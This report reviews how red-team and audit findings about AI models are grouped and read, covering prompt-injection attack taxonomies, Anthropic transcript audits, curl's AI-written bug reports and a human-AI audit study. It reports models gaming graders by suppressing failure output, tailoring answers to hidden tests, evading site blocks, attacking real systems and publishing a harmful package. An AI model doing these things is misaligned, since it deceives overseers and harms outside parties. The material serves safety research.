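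Thousands of near-copies can distort the dictionary, much as they distort k-means. PIPETTE uses 32 components, and minimising the total error favours components that fit the most common explanations. To limit this, PIPETTE adds explanations only from attacks that score below 0.5 on the existing dictionary. If a red team built a dictionary from all its findings without such a filter, a rare technique could end up with no component of its own.

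### Do the components match real techniques?

He and colleagues tested the components indirectly. They divided each tool's attacks into nine stages by time of discovery and, for each stage, built a dictionary from everything found up to that point. They scored how well each dictionary explained a family of attacks that none of the tools had trained on. If a tool keeps finding techniques that the unseen attacks also use, the score should rise.

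On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two stages, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. The RL-Hammer and PISmith collections kept growing, but their coverage of the unseen attacks, by this measure, did not. The drop in PISmith's score may partly reflect the distortion from near-copies, because adding attacks cannot remove techniques already in the collection.

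In their earlier paper, He and colleagues tested whether the score is related to robustness. They divided two attacker runs into five phases, retrained a fresh defender on each phase's attacks, and scored how well a fixed dictionary explained those attacks. Without a reward for new techniques, the score rose from 0.80 to 0.86 and an unseen attack's success rate rose from 20% to 25%. With the reward, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.66 and the success rate fell from 50% to 20%. The score and the success rate moved in the same direction in both runs, but the final success rates are only five points apart, and much of the second run's improvement comes from its high initial success rate.

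Neither experiment shows that a component corresponds to what a person would call a technique. He and colleagues say they have not validated the grading model against human labels.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, provide a more direct test. They built PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injection with six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. A language model labelled 8,663 attacks from public datasets, and the first author labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels agreed closely, with an F1 score of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, but the comparison used only one person, who had helped write the taxonomy.

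They then clustered embeddings of the attacks without using the labels. They instructed the embedding model to represent how an attack is constructed and ignore what the attacker requests. The clusters' agreement with the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, and clearly lower without the instruction. Red-teamers can therefore improve their clusters by adding this instruction, but many attacks will probably still be grouped with others that use a different technique. Some mismatch is probably unavoidable when each attack can join only one cluster, because the median attack template from public benchmarks combines three techniques.

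### Counting techniques with a fixed list

In *AUTOPI*, the same two researchers (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) used the taxonomy to compare attacking systems. The paper describes AutoPI, which tries every sub-technique in the taxonomy in turn and reworks the attempts that fail. They ran it and three other recent attackers against Qwen3.6-35B on up to 949 scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. They also tried a single fixed template with the goal filled in.

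The table compares the share of scenarios each system broke using the same amount of computing. The technique counts come from longer runs for the three rival attackers. A system with more successes has more chances to show a new technique, so the fourth column gives the average number of techniques in samples of 98 successes from each system. The last column is the Vendi score, an effective number of different texts that would be 1 for 98 identical attacks and 98 for 98 unrelated ones.

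| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Techniques per 98 successes | Effective number of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 | 9.7 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 | 9.7 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 | 5.9 |
| AutoDojo | not reported | 21 | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| Fixed template | 10.4% | 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The fixed template broke 98 scenarios, so one text produced 98 findings. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI but succeeded with ten fewer techniques, and more than 99% of its successes used the same technique. Together, AutoPI and the three competing methods succeeded with all 34 techniques, so any one of the competing methods alone would have missed at least 12 of them.

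The embedding results depend on the embedding model. The last column uses one instructed to represent technique. With a general-purpose model and no instruction, PIMiner came first and Climbing the Hill was about level with AutoPI, even though its equal-sized sample contained six fewer techniques than AutoPI's. A red team that judged variety by general-purpose embeddings would have missed that difference.

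AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it searches the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use for scoring. To limit this bias, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label every attack from its text alone, without using AutoPI's intended technique. The model labelled each text three times, and they kept the labels that appeared in at least two of the three answers. The average overlap between two answers was 0.84 for sub-techniques, 0.90 for techniques and 0.96 for classes.

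A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so one author also settled 120 disputed labels in a set of 64 texts. Measured against the resulting reference labels, a single answer from the model had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87 for sub-techniques. This check would not catch mistakes that the model made in every answer. Only 73% of the successful attacks that AutoPI wrote for a particular sub-technique were labeled with that sub-technique. Either AutoPI often strayed from its instructions or the labels left out some of what it did.

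The labelling model's safety filter also blocked 5.2% of the requests. Damianakis and Psounis left out texts with fewer than two answers, which removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios from the technique counts. In a red-team review, a filter like this could remove some of the most dangerous findings, so a person should read any findings it blocks.

### Reading by technique and by consequence

These results are good reason not to count each finding, or each differently worded finding, as a separate weakness. Sorting by technique may also save a lot of reading time. At three minutes per finding, reading three findings for each of 34 techniques would take about five hours, compared with 15 hours for three from each of 100 clusters. One finding can also serve as an example of several techniques, which could reduce the reading further. However, none of these studies measured reading time, and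 the saving depends on accurate labels.

Attacks that use the same technique do not necessarily have the same cause. To test for a shared cause, as the repair test does for software crashes, researchers could retrain a model on attacks that use one technique and see which other attacks stop working. Damianakis and Psounis did not retrain a model on AutoPI's attacks, so it is unclear whether their 34 techniques would need 34 separate repairs.

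Sorting by technique can also hide the most serious findings, because PIAtlas excludes the attacker's goal by design. If five of the 788 labelled successes from Climbing the Hill leaked private files and the rest did little harm, a reviewer who read three random successes from its dominant technique would almost certainly miss all five. Ranking findings by novelty would not help either, because a serious leak using a familiar technique would rank near the bottom.

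For tests like these, reviewers can account for consequences with little extra work, because each test specifies the attacker's goal and a program checks whether the agent carried it out. He et al. used 35 such goals in their larger set of tests. Reading one finding for each goal and one for each of 34 techniques would take 69 readings, or about three and a half hours. Reading one for every combination of goal and technique could take up to 1,190 readings, or 60 hours, though many combinations would probably contain no findings.

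ASPIRE counts each combination of consequence, method and environment as one vulnerability. Damianakis and Psounis report that ASPIRE succeeded more often when it only refined attacks that already worked (45.5%) than when it only explored (40.0%), but it found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

The assigned goal doesn't fully indicate the harm, since an agent can also delete or reveal something outside that goal. Chatbot tests often have no program that checks the outcome, so their reviewers would need to combine the technique labels with a severity score based on the full reply.

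## What developers and security teams report from practice

AI developers choose which items people read from collections far larger than those in the published experiments, and maintainers of popular software now receive large numbers of AI-written security reports. Neither group has a complete list of the real failures to check against, so their accounts can include a missed failure only if someone later found it another way.

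### How Anthropic selects transcripts

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4, the report released with the model, describes an audit in which one model poses as a user and tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. Staff wrote 207 instructions for the auditing model, such as to try to argue the tested model into betraying its users. Tests of the final version of Claude Opus 4 produced 414 transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 on ten traits, including deception, unexpected initiative and strangeness.

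People also spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts from several versions of the model. Twenty hours is just under three minutes for each of 414 transcripts, so they probably did not read every one closely.

A year later the volumes were much larger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an audit of this kind and a review of the model's behaviour during training. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 adds a review by specialists in particular harms.

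| Review | Transcripts | Automated step | What people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, audit | 414 | A judge scored ten traits | At least 20 hours of transcripts, from several versions |
| Claude Opus 4.8, audit | 2,600 sessions | A judge scored several dozen traits | Number not given for the audit alone |
| Claude Opus 4.8, training | Several hundred thousand | A model summarised the transcripts and scored every summary | Summaries and related transcripts, number not given |
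| Claude Mythos 5.1, harmful requests | Number not given | Models' answers graded by type of harm | Transcripts from each area, number not given |

For the whole Opus 4.8 assessment, experts read "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts, while the tests alone generated tens or hundreds of thousands. The work took over a hundred hours of expert time. A hundred hours would allow six minutes for each of 1,000 transcripts. Anthropic says the transcripts were "sampled by a variety of means", but doesn't say how many were chosen by score, at random or in some other way.

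These accounts discuss scores more than clusters. Clustering does appear in the Claude 4 card, where Anthropic used Clio and another analysis tool, Docent, on a sample of training transcripts. Anthropic found reward hacking and tasks that staff had accidentally made impossible. A faulty training task can cause either problem repeatedly, so both suit a method that looks for groups.

For Opus 4.8, scoring every summary helped expose a less common problem. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. For example, it might guess what a hidden test would check and tailor its answer to that guess. A random sample of 300 transcripts would have had a 74% chance of containing no such episode, but the several hundred thousand scored summaries should have covered hundreds of them.

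The summaries may have lost other unusual details. Anthropic used recursive summarisation, in which a model summarises pieces of a record and then summarises the summaries. If each round had an 80% chance of keeping an unusual detail, the detail would survive two rounds 64% of the time. The card gives no estimate of how often such details were lost.

Anthropic also runs automated monitors over most internal use of its models. They found attempts by Opus 4.8 to get around a block on certain websites in less than 0.01% of the outputs they checked. They also found a single case involving an automated grader that checked whether the model had finished its work but received only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 read the grader's script, stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of view. A program that summarises or embeds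 only the end of a transcript would miss such failures too, and clustering could then place the transcript among ordinary successes.

Policy experts who read conversations with Mythos 5.1 noticed that the model sometimes set a limit and then relaxed it later in the conversation. The automated results give the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so they don't show how the others went wrong. Reading a few examples from each group of failures is a good way to find such patterns, provided that people read the whole conversation.

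An average can also hide a rare failure. If 413 audit transcripts score 1 for deception and one scores 10, the average is 1.02. For Claude 4, Anthropic published both the average and the number of transcripts scoring above 5, which would include the single case. The main audit charts for Opus 4.8 show averages over about 2,600 sessions, where one such case would be even harder to see.

Reporting the share above a threshold helps only if readers know what the threshold means. According to the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is in a test. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how common such awareness was. A red-team report that counted "severe" clusters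 without defining severity would have the same problem.

### A search for seven runs among 481 million

In July 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had attacked real computer systems during security tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on July 30.

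Anthropic had relied on AI agents to finish the search quickly, and the search missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while collecting records for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A program first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

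The four incidents involved seven runs, because one of them included four runs of the same test against the same company. Six of the seven runs belonged to the incidents from the first search. A random sample of 300 from that search's 141,000 transcripts would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of them.

Reading representatives from clusters would probably have failed too. The task in these tests is to break into a machine, so a real attack can look very much like a successful exercise. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. An embedding based on attack technique would tend to put those runs among ordinary solutions to the same test, and the medoid of that cluster would almost certainly be harmless. Even if the embedding separated the four runs, they would be too few to form a cluster under HDBSCAN's usual minimum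 of five.

In a different run, Claude Mythos 5 registered an email address, opened an account on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and published a package there that contained harmful code. Fifteen systems installed the package. Those steps are unusual for a test of this kind, so the run might have stood out as a noise point, outside every cluster. But if 5% of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts were noise, people would have 460,000 to read. At three minutes each, that would take 23,000 hours, and a run that lasted between 10 and 34 hours would probably take longer than three minutes to review.

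Automated reading of every flagged transcript avoids this problem, because a rare run doesn't have to represent other runs to be read. But the first filter would miss a run that reached the internet without leaving a recognisable address in the transcript, and Claude could misjudge a flagged transcript.

The second search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But if each incident had the same independent chance of detection, that chance could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar one would be. For the same reason, the two searches aren't independent and can't be used as if they were to estimate how many incidents both missed.

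A random check of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first filter left unreviewed would not settle whether incidents were missed either. To rule out ten or more missed incidents with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 26% of the transcripts, or more than 120 million, and recognise every incident they saw. The absence of further incidents in the search does not give a miss rate, because undiscovered incidents cannot be counted. Anthropic could learn more by adding transcripts from runs that had deliberate, harmless internet access and counting how many passed through both stages.

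Reviewers cannot find a failure that was never collected, whether they read every finding or only representative ones. The first search missed the fourth incident for this reason, and a better judge or clustering algorithm would not have helped. A separate incident became known only because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported it from its own tests. Some failures may not be in anyone's records. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never run a security test that both gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real and had no solution within its intended limits.

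### When the summary repeats the model's mistake

A monitor can also accept a model's mistaken account of its own actions, and the same error can affect clustering based on summaries. If a model repeatedly but mistakenly writes that it is working in a simulation, a summary may report a successful simulated attack, and the clustering program will group the run with thousands of harmless exercises.

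One remedy is to summarise what the model did and what came back, without its explanations. Anthropic has some evidence for this from the PyPI incident. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual outputs from the run, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run. A red team could therefore make two summaries of each finding, one with the model's reasoning and one without, and send a person the findings where the two conflict. This would still miss cases where the actions alone look harmless.

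Human reviewers may also need to read a transcript more than once. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had appeared to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. After a fuller analysis of the same transcripts, it concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence to the contrary and had acted recklessly. If reviewers had applied the first verdict to a cluster of similar runs, they would have had to correct all of them.

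### AI-written security reports at curl

Software maintainers usually have to judge findings that other people send them. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. His October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), describe two waves of AI-written reports with different problems.

Many reports in the first wave were fabricated. One described a function that did not exist, a crash that did not happen and an invented debugging session. Clustering on text could group reports like this with real ones, because an invented memory error can read much like a real one. The verdict on one representative would then be wrong for part of the cluster. Stenberg ended curl's payments for security reports at the start of February 2026, after what he calls "signal to noise bankruptcy".

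The later reports were much better, and the share of fabricated ones stayed low. Stenberg describes them as technically correct and "accurate often enough", but often wrong about security, since a report may describe a real bug that no attacker could use. He therefore tracks confirmed vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs and fabrications separately. A red team that records only whether a finding is real would not distinguish harmless faults from dangerous ones.

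Checking the better reports also takes longer. Stenberg puts the work at "hours to days per issue", most of it spent understanding the report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability. Once he has confirmed a problem, the fix is usually quick.

Duplicates are common because several people run the same tools on the same code. Grouping could help, but someone still has to check each different bug once. Suppose 100 reports describe 60 bugs and each report takes four hours to check. Perfect grouping would cut the work from 400 hours to 240. Merging two different bugs would save another four hours, but the maintainer might then close a real vulnerability as a duplicate.

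Stenberg also quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity. At 30 minutes per finding, reviewing all 3,560 would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000. Reading three findings from each of 100 clusters would take 150 hours, and reading all the high-severity findings would take 500. A team that wanted to avoid missing a serious flaw might reasonably choose the second option, although that option relies on the severity ratings. Contrast Security sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such scans are expensive to use.

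Another problem is vulnerability chaining, in which an attacker combines several flaws that would do little damage alone. Reports of two such flaws may share neither wording nor cause, so clustering will usually separate them. A reviewer who reads one example from each cluster may correctly judge both flaws minor but miss the attack that combines them. Red-team findings can combine in the same way. A model that reveals the name of a private file in one test and sends any named file in another may be more dangerous than either finding suggests.

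Stenberg expects the number of reports to keep rising but says that new findings tend to be less serious. This does not show that the remaining flaws are also less serious, because he cannot inspect flaws that nobody has reported.

### Which tasks people should keep

Human review does not guarantee a careful decision. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks in spring 2026 faster than staff could filter or fix them. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, and faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. With label propagation, one such mistake on a representative finding would dismiss every similar finding in its cluster.

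Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested a more deliberate division of work. After 15 meetings with three industry practitioners, they divided an audit into six tasks:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Thinking of attacks | AI proposes, a person chooses |
| Reading replies and deciding what to try next | A person |
| Identifying failures | AI flags, a person confirms or dismisses |
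| Writing the report | AI drafts, a person edits |
| Grouping reports from many audits | AI |
| Deciding which failures matter | A person |

The grouping relies on the reports' existing labels for attack strategy, type of failure and product. People can open any group and read its conversations, including those where the attack failed, so they can see whether five successful attacks came from ten attempts or 500.

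To test the first four tasks, Park and colleagues asked 71 students to attack a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. About half had AI help first. Most had never done red teaming. The students judged that 11 of their 248 attempts without help succeeded (4%), compared with 51 of 310 with help (16%).

AI help also raised the average number of attack strategies each student tried from 2.5 to 3.3. But the class as a whole tried every listed strategy even without help, so the AI's suggestions mainly spread known strategies to more people. Six students said the suggestions had narrowed their own ideas. If many red-teamers use the same source of suggestions, their findings may become more alike before anyone clusters them.

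The students changed little of what the AI wrote. It flagged 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and the students recorded the same type of failure as the AI for 264 of these and the same severity for 222. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unedited. One student admitted to spending little time "actually thinking about it" when working with the AI.

However, the students counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful, so they must have decided that the attack had failed in most of the 275 flagged cases. They seem to have judged success themselves but often kept the AI's labels, which then determined how the system grouped the reports. A red team could reduce the AI's influence by having people record a failure type and severity before they see its suggestion, at least for a sample of reports.

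The study can't show whether the students' decisions were right, because no independent expert judged the conversations. Students with AI help rated 43% of attempts as high or critical severity, compared with 14% without it. The attacks may have been more harmful, or the AI's ratings may have influenced the students. Park and colleagues also introduced all three forms of help at once, so they could not fully separate the effect of each.

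They then interviewed four practitioners for about an hour each while the practitioners explored the grouped results. One began with the largest category of failures. Another put privacy, fairness and policy breaches first, however rare they were, because her team would have to escalate them. A third looked at severity before frequency. Four people are too few to show what practitioners generally want, but a reading order fixed by cluster size would have suited only some of them.

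The practitioners also wanted to check the AI tools themselves, including whether the attack suggestions were up to date and varied enough. These checks matter when a team compares two rounds of testing. If a cluster disappears after a fix, the tested model may have improved, but the attacking model may also have changed, or a new version of the judge may no longer flag the failure. To find out which happened, the team needs to rerun the old attacks with the same judge.
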